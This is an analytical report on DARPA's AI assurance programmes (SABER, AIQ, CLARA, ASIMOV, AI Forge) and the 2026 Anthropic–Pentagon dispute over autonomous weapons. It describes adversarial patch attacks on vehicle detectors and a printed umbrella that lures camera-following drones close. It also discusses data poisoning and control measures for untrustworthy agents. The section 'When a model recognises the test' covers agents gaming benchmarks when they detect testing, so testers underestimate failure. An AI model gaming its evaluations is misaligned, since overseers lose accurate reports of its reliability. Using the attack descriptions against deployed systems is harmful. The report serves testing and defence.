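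DARPA's *SABER* web page calls the security risks of AI on the battlefield "largely unknown". Researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks under controlled conditions, often with full access to the model and full control of its input. On the battlefield, a printed pattern also has to work in glare and rain, from changing distances and angles, and against a system whose details the attacker may not know. The solicitation treats earlier results as an upper bound on how well attacks work and leaves open whether real attacks come close to it. SABER could therefore find that the danger is smaller than researchers feared. DARPA also has an interest in settling the question because, as it notes, known weaknesses may make the Pentagon less willing to adopt AI.

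The programme covers ground vehicles and rotary-wing drones that the military could field within one to three years. It covers only models that interpret data, such as those that recognise objects, and not generative AI. It doesn't include air defences, though a drone that picks out a target on camera has much the same task as an automated interceptor.

DARPA's plan divides the work among three groups. Companies and universities develop the attack tools, and one of them combines the tools into a single toolkit. Existing developers of military autonomy supply the vehicles and drones. A government team plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and assesses their effect. The tool developers and the government team together form the red team, which DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) defines as people authorised to imitate an adversary's attack. Because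 the government team assesses its own attacks, an outside assessor would make the results more credible.

The red team can combine four kinds of means: physical objects such as printed patterns, attacks designed around the AI model, computer intrusion, and electronic warfare, which interferes with sensors or radio links. One can make another easier. For example, an intrusion might reveal the model, which would help the team design something that misleads the camera. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages the programme, notes in his slides, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), that nobody had combined all four in this way. He told SIGNAL Media, in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data and communications around it.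 *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) criticises the testing of generative AI on similar grounds.

SABER's red team may break into a vehicle's computer to corrupt its vision model, but may not take over the steering directly. This restriction makes sense for measuring the risk that AI adds, but a real enemy would use whichever route was easiest, so a vehicle that did well in SABER could still be easy to hijack. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that testing only the AI components, or only the ordinary software, fails to imitate real attackers.

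SABER's red team starts without passwords or a copy of the model. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that officials will vary how much the team knows, from full access to almost none. Keeping the model secret gives much protection only if attacks fail without full access.

In the same document, a bidder asked whether the systems would be fully autonomous. DARPA replied that the red team's effectiveness would depend on degrading both the system and the decisions of a human on the loop. DARPA also plans to experiment with how noticeable the attacks are. These trials could produce evidence, now very scarce, on whether a human supervisor notices when someone is deceiving the system.

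### The exercises and how DARPA scores them

SABER has two nine-month exercises, each with four experiments lasting at least a week. In the first, a ground vehicle drives itself across rough terrain, and the red team tries to reduce its average speed. In the second, the red team tries to make drones fail in missions such as reconnaissance or strikes. The ground vehicle probably has cameras, thermal sensors, GPS, radar and a laser scanner, so the attackers may have to deceive several at once, but the vehicle's route is fairly predictable. The drones have fewer sensors but can approach from any direction.

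The score for the red team is

*R* = 1 / (*θ*ₚ*P* + *θ*ₜ*T* + *θ*꜀*C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights *θ* add up to 1. The first experiment uses existing techniques to set a baseline. DARPA wants *R* to be 10% higher in the second experiment, 20% higher in the third and 40% higher in the fourth.

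*R* can rise by 40% without the attack doing more damage. Suppose performance has a weight of one half, and time and cost a quarter each. An attack that slows the vehicle by 20% and scores 0.5 for both time and cost gives *R* = 1/(0.4 + 0.125 + 0.125) = 1.54. If the team reduces time and cost to 0.12 each, *R* rises by 41% to 2.17, although the attack still slows the vehicle by 20%. Cheaper attacks do help an attacker, who can use them more often, but anyone judging the vehicle would want to see *P* separately.

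A 20% loss in average speed could mean that the vehicle drives a little slower on every run, or that it drives normally on four runs and doesn't move on the fifth. Soldiers who depend on it for supplies could plan around the first problem much more easily than the second.

### Contracts but no published results

DARPA planned to begin SABER in November 2025, but the first known contracts came later. BAE Systems received $3.9 million and Lockheed Martin $4.7 million in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The known awards total $12.6 million.

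No results from the exercises were public by early December 2026, and DARPA had not said which experiments had taken place. If the 24-month schedule started in February 2026, the ground exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027, the drone exercise would run from March to November 2027, and the programme would end in January 2028.

Much of what SABER finds may stay secret. Participants in the exercises need a security clearance, and DARPA must approve any publication. This is reasonable, since a list of working attacks would help an enemy. DARPA could still publish how many systems the team degraded, and by how much, without describing the methods.

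### What attacks achieve outside the laboratory

Public research gives some idea of what SABER may find, though "physical" tests differ greatly in how realistic they are. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports a 100% success rate, but the researchers projected the camouflage in near darkness and had few samples. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports 66% to 73%, depending on the type of detector, with camouflage on a 1:18 scale model car. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) argues that most physical evaluations are unsystematic and hard to compare. Its tests used cardboard figures and a screen in a laboratory.

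*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) came closer to field conditions by placing printed patterns on and around real cars and photographing them from 40 to 60 metres up. With a pattern on the roof, the detector's score for the car fell to between 20% and 34% of its normal value. A score of 0.9, for example, would fall to between 0.18 and 0.31. A system that reports anything above 0.5 would then miss the car, while one that reports anything above 0.15 would still find it but raise more false alarms. Strips around the car worked best in simulation, reducing the score by 86%, but the roof pattern worked better outdoors, so anyone relying on image tests alone would have focused on the wrong attack. The researchers also had full knowledge of the detector, YOLOv3, which is an old model.

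In a similar experiment, *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed patterns using only colours their printer could reproduce and sized them to fit a vehicle's roof. The printed versions did not detectably fool the models. However, the test was too small to rule out success rates below 13.3%, so the 12.1% they measured in simulation remains possible. About 21 independent trials without a success would give the same limit with 95% confidence.

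The same study found that most of the apparent success against object detectors came from having any object on the roof, whatever was printed on it. Other experiments may therefore overstate an attack's effect unless they include a harmless object of the same size for comparison. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) included one in a simple road test. The detector found a pedestrian holding a blank sheet of paper with a confidence above 0.9 but missed the same person holding a printed pattern.

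*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) reports the most worrying result for drones, because the researchers tested whole systems. They used an umbrella with a printed pattern against drones that follow a person by camera. The pattern made the drone's software misjudge the distance, so the drone flew closer. UC Irvine (2026), the researchers' university, says an attacker could then capture the drone or make it crash. Conference notes on the work (Xie, 2026, *FlyTrap*) report that the attack drew drones to within half a metre in every closed-loop experiment, in which the drone reacted to what it saw, and also worked on three commercial models. *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (2026) describes about a year of tests in various outdoor settings.

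These were small civilian drones, so the result does not directly apply to military ones. But some Ukrainian interceptors also use software to follow a target on camera in the final part of their flight. They fly much faster and often use thermal cameras, which would make an attack harder. A system that also had radar could check the camera's distance estimate against a second measurement.

Taken together, the studies support DARPA's premise. Attacks sometimes work outdoors and sometimes don't, and simulations predict poorly which will.

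### What a red team can establish

A red team that makes a vehicle stop has proved that the vehicle has a weakness, at least under that day's conditions. How much the weakness matters depends on whether an enemy could create the same conditions, so SABER also measures time and cost.

A red team's failure to find anything is much harder to interpret. Suppose a system has an even chance of having a serious weakness, and the red team would find that weakness with probability *q*. If the red team finds nothing, the chance that the system has a serious weakness is (1 − *q*)/(2 − *q*).

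| Chance that the team finds an existing weakness, *q* | Chance of a weakness after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 20% | 44% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 90% | 9% |

If a weak red team finds no flaws, that is therefore almost no evidence that the system is secure. The rule of three doesn't help here, because an enemy will look for cases unlike those in the test. An enemy may also have years to study a system that the red team attacked for a few weeks.

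Testers could estimate *q* by planting known weaknesses and counting how many the team finds. If the team finds six out of ten, *q* may be about 60%, though planted flaws could be easier or harder to find than real ones. GARD's test dummies are a step towards this. SABER's hypothesis is only that a red team with its tools will do better than one without them, and the experiments could confirm that without establishing *q*.

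SABER shares its findings with the developers, but DARPA has put defence outside the programme's scope, so someone else has to repair the flaws the team finds. Experience from GARD suggests that a repair made for one attack may fail against the next. A red team should therefore attack the system again after each repair.

### The vehicles are ahead of the tests

In DARPA's published answers to bidders' questions, one bidder refers to RACER as the ground vehicle in SABER, and DARPA does not correct this. RACER, a DARPA programme that began in 2021, developed software for driving off road without GPS or a prepared map. According to DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026), Army engineers used it in a mine-clearing demonstration in October 2025. In November, when SABER was due to begin, a cavalry regiment sent RACER vehicles on reconnaissance in a mock battle.

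Development of military robots continued in 2026 while SABER was starting. Overland AI, which grew out of RACER, took two vehicles to a military exercise in Morocco (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Overland AI demonstrates autonomous maneuver and battlefield networking in joint military exercise*). Harper (2026), in *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo*, describes plans for a joint demonstration of ground robots in North Dakota in mid-October. The same month, Campbell and Slayton (2026), in *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets*, reported a test at Fort Knox of robots that can also coordinate attacks.

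These were trials and exercises, where a deceived robot does little harm. Bastian wants thorough red teaming before the Army deploys such vehicles on a large scale, and there may still be time for that. But a system that in early 2025 was one to three years from deployment could be in service by early 2028, about when SABER would finish on the schedule above.

Fast retraining makes it harder for a red team to keep up. DARPA says that adapting RACER's software to new terrain used to take weeks and now takes a day. SABER's experiments are two or three months apart, so developers could have replaced the model dozens of times before the red team returned. A new version may no longer have the weakness the team found, or may have a different one. SABER does include the retraining process among its targets, which a test of a single finished model would miss.

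The timetable is even tighter for counter-drone weapons. Hegseth's memo gives officials 30 days to act on a request for approval, while one SABER exercise takes nine months. A ready-made toolkit could make a week of test attacks possible within those 30 days. This may be the programme's main benefit for air defence. DARPA intends to pass the tools to the Pentagon's operational testing office and US Cyber Command, among others. These organisations would also need trained people and somewhere to work. Bastian noted in slides from March 2025 that the Pentagon had no test ground for this kind of red teaming and no proper guidelines for certifying the teams.

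## AIQ, CLARA and AI Forge: DARPA's work on newer kinds of AI

Assured Autonomy and SABER study software with a narrow job, such as steering an aircraft along a taxiway or recognising objects. In the simplified taxiing model, a computer could check all nine of the network's possible estimates. A large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text and can attempt almost any task described in words, has no such short list of outputs. The same model might summarise a radar log, propose a plan for assigning interceptors or write the software that assigns them.

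DARPA therefore widened its research from whether a known component would stay within known limits to also include what a general-purpose model can do and when it will fail. For air defence, this matters mainly in command software. An interceptor doesn't need a language model to steer, but the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for AI agents in battle management. These are models that plan and carry out a series of actions by themselves. Even an agent that never fires a weapon might decide which warnings reach an officer, and in what order.

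### AIQ and the limits of a test score

DARPA introduced AIQ (Artificial Intelligence Quantified) in May 2024, arguing that generative AI was speeding up decisions and that the military needed guarantees before relying on it. Developers mostly test such models with quizzes like those given to people. DARPA's *AIQ* argues that a model may answer a reworded question differently, and that real use differs from the quiz far more than a rewording does. The programme's hypothesis is that mathematics combined with better measurement can guarantee what a model will do.

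A small example shows how a guarantee differs from a benchmark average. Suppose a model gives each radar track a threat score between 0 and 1, based only on speed, and a defence treats any track above 0.5 as a missile. The model labels 990 of 1,000 recorded tracks correctly. This 99% average is a fair guide to its accuracy on similar sets of tracks, but the ten errors might all fall within a narrow range of speeds, which an enemy could exploit every time.

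Now suppose a mathematician proves that the score *f* never changes by more than 0.01 when the speed changes by 1 metre per second. For any two speeds *x* and *y*:

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ 0.01 × |*x* − *y*|

A Lipschitz bound limits how much a model's score can change when its input changes. For example, the score might change by at most 0.01 for each metre per second of a track's speed, with the label changing when the score falls below 0.5. If a track at 250 metres per second scores 0.8, every track between 220 and 280 metres per second will then get the same label, including those at speeds nobody tested. DARPA's 2024 call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, lists Lipschitz bounds among the promising methods.

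The bound guarantees that the model's labels are consistent, but not that they are correct. The model would label a friendly jet at 260 metres per second a missile every time. The guarantee also covers the narrowest range of speeds when the model is least certain, since a score of 0.52 fixes the label only for speeds within 2 metres per second.

Language makes such proofs much harder. "Fire" and "do not fire" differ by only two words but should lead to opposite actions. Two reports that share almost no words may also describe the same aircraft. A mathematician would first have to define which sentences are close in meaning, and there is no generally accepted way to do that.

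AIQ works at three levels. At the first and lowest, researchers predict how a model will do on specific problems from its results on other problems. At the second, they try to predict its performance on a class of problems, for instance by identifying the underlying skills the class requires. At the third, they ask which model designs suit which kinds of problem, such as whether Llama or Phi-2, two openly available models, would be better at logical reasoning. The third level may matter most to the Pentagon, which wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of release. A result about a design could carry over to later models that share it, whereas a guarantee for one model does not automatically cover its successor.

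For specific problems, success means predicting a value within 5% of the test value. That is a modest target for air defence. If the test value is an accuracy of 99%, a prediction of 95% meets the target, though it implies five times as many errors. A theory could meet the target for a classifier like Patriot's even if it couldn't be used to tell an error rate of one in a million from one in a hundred.

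DARPA cites research that traced some apparently sudden jumps in AI ability to the way evaluators scored the answers. For example, a model that gets each digit right 80% of the time will produce a correct ten-digit number in only 11% of cases (0.8^10). At 95% per digit, it will do so in 60%. A test that gives credit only for a perfect number makes this steady improvement look abrupt. A military engagement is also a chain of steps, so a system can score well on each step and still often fail overall.

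The programme has two 18-month phases. Some teams develop the theories, and others test them on real models. SAM Daily's contract notice *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025) records an award to SRI International on 15 May 2025. If the work started then, it will end in May 2028. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) announced a $3.7 million contract for MAGNET, software that checks the theories' predictions on full-scale models and deliberately difficult data.

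Shafto, AIQ's programme manager, wrote in *Combining theory and benchmarks*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, that there is "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". He described AIQ's first year in terms of "promising avenues" towards guarantees.

### CLARA and conclusions that come with a proof

CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering), which DARPA opened to bidders in February 2026, combines machine learning with automated reasoning. In automated reasoning, software derives conclusions logically from facts and explicit rules. According to a briefing by the programme's manager, *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026), machine learning applies to many problems but offers weak assurance, while automated reasoning offers strong assurance on a narrow range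 of problems.

Developers already connect language models to separate reasoning programs. DARPA's *CLARA* calls this "tack-on" approach a safeguard with important limits. A separate program can check only the questions the model sends it. CLARA's researchers are supposed to build reasoning into the learning system itself, during both training and use, so that people can trace and check each conclusion.

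Suppose an air defence follows these three rules:

- A track is hostile if a neural network classifies it as a missile, it is approaching, and it has not answered an IFF query.
- A missing answer counts only if the defence's own IFF equipment passed its last self-test.
- No track is hostile inside a corridor reserved for returning aircraft.

If the software labels a track hostile, it can list the facts and rules behind the label. The self-test rule might have helped the cruiser USS Gettysburg in 2024, whose crew did not know that its IFF equipment had stopped working. If the equipment had failed its self-test, the software could not have labelled the returning jets hostile, and it could have displayed the reason. This assumes that the self-test would have detected the fault, which was a software problem.

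Engineers can also check the rules completely. The rules depend on five yes-or-no facts, which can combine in 32 ways, and they classify a track as hostile in exactly one of them. Twenty such facts would have about a million combinations, which a computer can still check. A neural network that takes pictures as input can't be checked this way because there are too many possible pictures.

However, the logic cannot correct a wrong fact, so a valid proof can still reach a false conclusion. In 2003 a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile and shot it down. The aircraft would have met all three conditions in the first rule, and the self-test rule would not have prevented the shot because the battery's own equipment was working. Only the corridor rule could have saved the aircraft, and only if commanders had reserved a corridor there.

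A proof might still have shown the crew how much depended on one classification. They had about a minute, enough time to read a few lines. An operator with one second per drone could not do that, so for fast attacks a proof would instead help engineers check the rules beforehand and investigators look for the error afterwards.

Grosof gives a similar example rule for targeting, which is not to attack if the target is too close to a school bus. The rule is easy to write, but the system has to recognise the bus. If an enemy tank carried the kind of sticker that makes software mistake a tank for a school bus, the rule would stop the system from attacking it.

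Real systems usually have to work with uncertain information. One bidder asked how probable it would have to be that terrorists were using a school before the software could accept a school bus inside the target area. The bidder added that any guarantee depends on accurate probabilities. In DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), officials replied that systems should also report how trustworthy their probabilities are, for example as a range.

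Giving a range around a probability is useful. If a network puts the chance that a track is a missile at 95%, with a range of 60% to 99%, a cautious rule could withhold fire until the lower figure exceeded 90%. But the network could give an unfamiliar object a narrow range around the wrong number. The officials also did not name a probability at which an attack would be acceptable, and engineers shouldn't be the ones to choose it.

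Reasoning with probabilities can require an impossible amount of computation. A full description of how 600 yes-or-no statements depend on one another needs about 2^600 numbers, which is more than 10^180. Grosof wants to exploit structure that makes the description smaller. For example, if the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, the software needs only 60 × 2^10, or 61,440, numbers.

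The shortcut is dangerous if the groups are not independent. Suppose a friendly aircraft has a 5% chance of failing to answer each of two IFF queries. If the failures are independent, it misses both in 1 case out of 400. If both answers depend on the same power supply, it could miss both in 1 case out of 20. Software that wrongly assumed independence would treat two missing answers as far stronger evidence of an enemy than they are. DARPA expects the systems to learn much of this structure from data, so mistakes in the data could also affect the logic.

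To succeed, a team must produce fully verifiable answers with an error rate no higher than the best existing method's. Computing time must not grow exponentially with the amount of knowledge, and explanations must be simple enough for people who aren't logicians. In the second phase, the system must also learn from less training data than competing methods. An independent group will validate the results, but each team proposes its own task and the existing methods to compare against, so a success in logistics would be weak evidence about target recognition.

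Grosof's main example of what rules can achieve is a 2015 pilot on banking regulations. He reports that it was about 1,000 times faster than the mostly manual process it was compared with and produced about 100 times fewer false alarms. But bank records already consist of definite names and numbers, while an air defence has to infer its facts from noisy sensors.

Each team can receive up to $2 million over two years. DARPA (2026) expected work to start on 22 June 2026, so the second phase should end in mid-2028.

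### Putting a number on ethical difficulty

ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) is a programme to find out whether testers can measure how well an autonomous weapon follows human ethical norms. DARPA (2024) awarded seven contracts to develop simulated scenarios of increasing ethical difficulty and ways to score a system's behaviour in them. CoVar received one worth $8 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military takes on question of when AI is the right thing*. Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* gives the programme's length as 24 months. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible", but he hoped it would at least help people agree on benchmarks.

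A framework from researchers at Kitware, which holds one of those contracts, and several other organisations shows how hard this is. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) tests a simulated drone that searches for targets such as a mobile radar. In its example of vehicle recognition, "ethical difficulty" depends on the time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude, which make a vehicle harder to see but don't create a moral dilemma. The scoring is also easy to misread, because a failed test is left out of the difficulty score and lowers a separate confidence figure instead. In one example, failing the easiest of three tests raises a system's difficulty score from 30 to 50 and lowers its confidence from 100% to 66%. An official who looked only at the difficulty score would therefore prefer this system to one that passed all three tests.

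### AI Forge and its fifteen challenges

AI Forge pays universities to work on problems that DARPA thinks companies neglect because solving them brings no quick profit. DARPA developed it with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now listed on the government's website as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In January 2026 the organisers met eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out the resulting fifteen challenges, five each in interpretability, control and adversarial robustness.

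The report lists what national security requires of AI, including "executing actions at a pace that exceeds traditional human oversight". DARPA does not present this speed as a danger to avoid, and the research is meant to find other ways of keeping such systems under control.

Interpretability research tries to establish why a model behaves as it does. DARPA wants methods that identify the causes of a decision, trace a failure back through a long series of actions, and explain it to different kinds of user. It warns that automated explanations can read well but misdescribe what the model did, leading people to trust the model too much. This matters for air defence because Patriot crews have trusted a wrong symbol on a screen, and a well-written but wrong explanation could be more persuasive than a symbol.

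The control challenges are about keeping a model's behaviour within what its operators intend. Models should recognise the limits of their competence and ask a person for help when the stakes are high. Other measures would restrict what an agent can access, correct it while it is running, and record where its components came from and what has changed since the last version. DARPA wants these restrictions to work even if the agent is untrustworthy.

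It is hard for a system to ask people for help and also act faster than they can oversee it. DARPA suggests that only high-stakes actions might have to wait for approval, while software monitors the rest. That could work for an office agent, which might read a file freely but need permission to delete it. But in air defence, every shot is a high-stakes action. If twenty drones arrive together, a system that asks about each one brings back the delay that automation was supposed to remove.

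DARPA's concerns about adversarial robustness go beyond the attacks on vision systems that SABER studies. The agency thinks it is probably impossible to guarantee the integrity of training data collected from the internet, and wants models that can tolerate some poisoned data. It also holds that the benefits of continual learning, in which a model keeps learning while in use, outweigh the risks. That is a large assumption for a weapon, because an enemy could feed the model misleading data, and even without an attack, the model would change after testers had approved it.

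### When a model recognises the test

DARPA's report also admits that today's fixed benchmarks for AI agents "do not credibly predict real-world performance". This is partly because the benchmarks leave out the complexity of real operations, and partly because capable agents can "game" them when they learn that they are being tested.

This breaks an assumption behind the statistics used for older systems, that a system fails as often in tests as in the field. Suppose an agent fails in 5% of real cases but recognises 90% of tests and never fails in those. Its failure rate in testing will be 10% × 5% = 0.5%, a tenth of the true figure. In 30,000 trials, testers would record about 150 failures and get a precise estimate of 0.5% instead of 5%. If the agent recognised every test, it would never fail in testing, however often it failed in the field. More trials of the same kind would not correct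 the estimate in either case.

Phalanx cannot do this, because its rules treat a test target like a missile with the same speed and heading. The problem arises with agents that can take in details of their situation and act on them. DARPA's proposed remedies include tests that change over time, sudden disruptions during a test, and red teams that look for deception. DARPA also wants estimates of rare but catastrophic failures, which average scores hide.

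DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months. The second list, on the programme's website (GovSignals, *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*), has nine challenges and adds assurance as a fourth area. One of the new challenges is to keep the case for trusting a system up to date as conditions change, which was also the aim of Assured Autonomy.

In August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed no active projects and no published outcomes. DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses to its first call for information. Projects last 12 months, and the GovSignals page gives a cap of $1.5 million each in the first cycle.

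### Safer weapons or unearned confidence?

The first argument for this research is that militaries are adopting these models anyway. Kraprayoon (2025) argues in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* that governments and companies need confidence in AI tools before they can benefit from them, and that this requires research into how the tools behave. Better evidence could also justify refusing a system. A safety officer who suspects that a classifier makes rare errors currently has little evidence to cite, but a proof that it is reliable only below a certain speed would be a concrete reason to restrict its use.

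Records of changes between model versions could be useful soonest. Directive 3000.09 and Hegseth's counter-drone memo both call for new reviews after large enough changes, but neither sets a threshold. If engineers could show how an update had altered a model's behaviour, officials could at least compare that change with a threshold if one were set.

The obvious weakness is timing. AIQ and CLARA will probably run until 2028, and an AI Forge project that had not started by August 2026 will not finish before August 2027. The Pentagon, meanwhile, wants both new commercial models and approvals for counter-drone systems within 30 days. The funding gap is also large. A hundred AI Forge projects at the first cycle's cap would cost $150 million, about 0.3% of the $54 billion the Pentagon requested for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group for fiscal year 2027.

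Late research is still worth having, since militaries will presumably be using such models in 2030. The more serious objection is that the research may create confidence too early or in the wrong places. DARPA hypothesises that AI Forge's research can speed up the adoption of AI. Suppose software makes 1,000 firing decisions a year by itself and gets 1% wrong, or 10 decisions. If research then halves the error rate, and this encourages commanders to automate 5,000 decisions a year, the software will make 25 errors a year.

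Automating the extra 4,000 decisions could still be right if people would have made more than 20 errors in them, or would have let attacks through by deciding too slowly. Somebody has to make that comparison, because a guarantee about the software alone doesn't show how well people would have done.

Guarantees can also mislead buyers, because a seller may shorten a proof about a precisely defined class of inputs to "mathematically guaranteed". Kitware's planned "evaluation cards" would record a system's constraints and the claims made about it, which could help prevent this if buyers read them. Until researchers have proved such results for a particular weapon, DARPA's funding of the research is no evidence that the weapon is safe, and suggests instead that the problem remains unsolved.

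### From a research result to a fielding decision

If AIQ produces a reliable bound for a model that helps assign interceptors, a developer would first have to turn the proof into a tool that other engineers can use. The service buying the system would then have to require that tool in its contract. Testers would have to check the bound on the actual system and find out how often real inputs fall outside the class the bound covers. A run-time monitor would have to detect such inputs and pass control to something safer. An official would also need the authority to refuse the system if the evidence was too weak.

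The programmes cover only the start of this route. Grosof classes CLARA as "6.1", the Pentagon's budget code for basic research, and lists defence applications, more mature tools and common standards as possible next steps. AIQ's researchers work with the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Pentagon. AI Forge teams will demonstrate their results to a governing council. The programme's government sponsors include the Army, Navy and Air Force, but those listed in August did not include the Pentagon's operational testing office, which would be among the most important users of better tests. SABER's tools, by contrast, are meant to go to that office.

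Directive 3000.09 makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. AIQ's results could inform those thresholds, and CLARA's methods could help show whether a system's rules meet them. But the directive doesn't require anyone to use either. Most automated defences are exempt from its senior reviews, and CSIS has urged the Pentagon to extend the directive to the command software that assigns targets. For such software, a new proof or test will affect what gets fielded only if a buyer asks for it or an official who can block deployment insists on it.

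## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic, which supplied the Pentagon with its large language model Claude, refused to let the military use the model in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When the talks failed, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, and the company sued.

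The dispute mixed up three questions: whether such models are reliable enough to select and attack targets, who should decide that, and whether a contract can enforce the decision.

### The contract and the ultimatum

The fullest public record of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed, for instance, offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

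In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to drop every restriction. The company gave up most of them but kept these two. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 then required an "any lawful use" clause in all the department's AI contracts.

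Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account by Anthropic's head of policy, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said he had many other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

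Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

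### Are the models reliable enough?

Anthropic does not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, and thought that even fully autonomous ones might prove critical. He objected that current models are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and argued that without proper oversight such weapons could not be relied on to show the judgment of trained troops. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

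The company published little evidence for this. In an email of 15 January, Amodei told Michael that Anthropic had based the limits on its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic's chief science officer said in a sworn statement that language models can depart from the aims of the people who trained them, or repeat mistaken judgments from their training data, and that the risk grows when they act with little supervision. These are reasons to expect errors, but they don't show how often Claude would pick the wrong target, and neither Amodei's statement nor Lin's ruling contains an error rate.

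That gap is less serious because Directive 3000.09 requires tests showing that a weapon will work, so Anthropic does not have to prove that Claude fails. Nobody has published such a test of any language model selecting targets. Amodei's conclusion was therefore reasonable on the public evidence, although he was describing the models of February 2026 and newer ones have appeared since.

The government's lawyers also argued in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department has trouble evaluating them, Fortune (2026) reported. They wanted to show that Anthropic could hide something harmful in a future version of Claude. At an earlier hearing in the other court case, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If testers cannot find a flaw that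 a supplier has planted, they will have as much trouble finding one that arose by accident, whichever company made the model.

Anthropic had the opposite difficulty. To show that sabotage was not a real danger, it relied on the tests that the Pentagon and its cloud providers run before approving each model. These tests use prompts that imitate real tasks. Relying on them is consistent with Anthropic's position on weapons, because a test that works for intelligence summaries may be far too weak for target selection. But it means Anthropic cannot treat every model as untestable.

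### Who decides?

The Pentagon's case was mainly about authority. Hegseth demanded access "for every LAWFUL purpose" and accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael wrote in the memo behind the designation that terms stricter than the law would give the company "an operational veto".

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also said it had no wish to develop what Anthropic feared, "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", as quoted by Common Dreams. In the department's view, the law and the Pentagon's own directive already govern such weapons, and a supplier should not add rules.

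A good reason for this view is that commanders cannot easily plan around terms that vary between suppliers and that each supplier interprets for itself. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier of critical AI creates "operational uncertainty" if it reserves control over lawful military uses. Another reason is that voters can remove the politicians who set military policy but not the head of a software company.

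Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Anthropic later described its two exceptions as concerning "high-level usage areas". The distinction between restricting areas of use and objecting to particular operations is sound, because a customer refused a product for one purpose can still buy a different product. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers, and Lin held that it could choose any AI supplier it liked. Anthropic's refusal would amount to a veto over operations only if the military could not replace Claude, and Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many alternatives.

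The Pentagon's appeal to existing rules is weaker. The directive allows weapons that fire without a person's approval, and a defense secretary can rewrite it. Parnell described what the department wanted in February, but an "any lawful use" clause would also cover any legal use a later secretary wanted.

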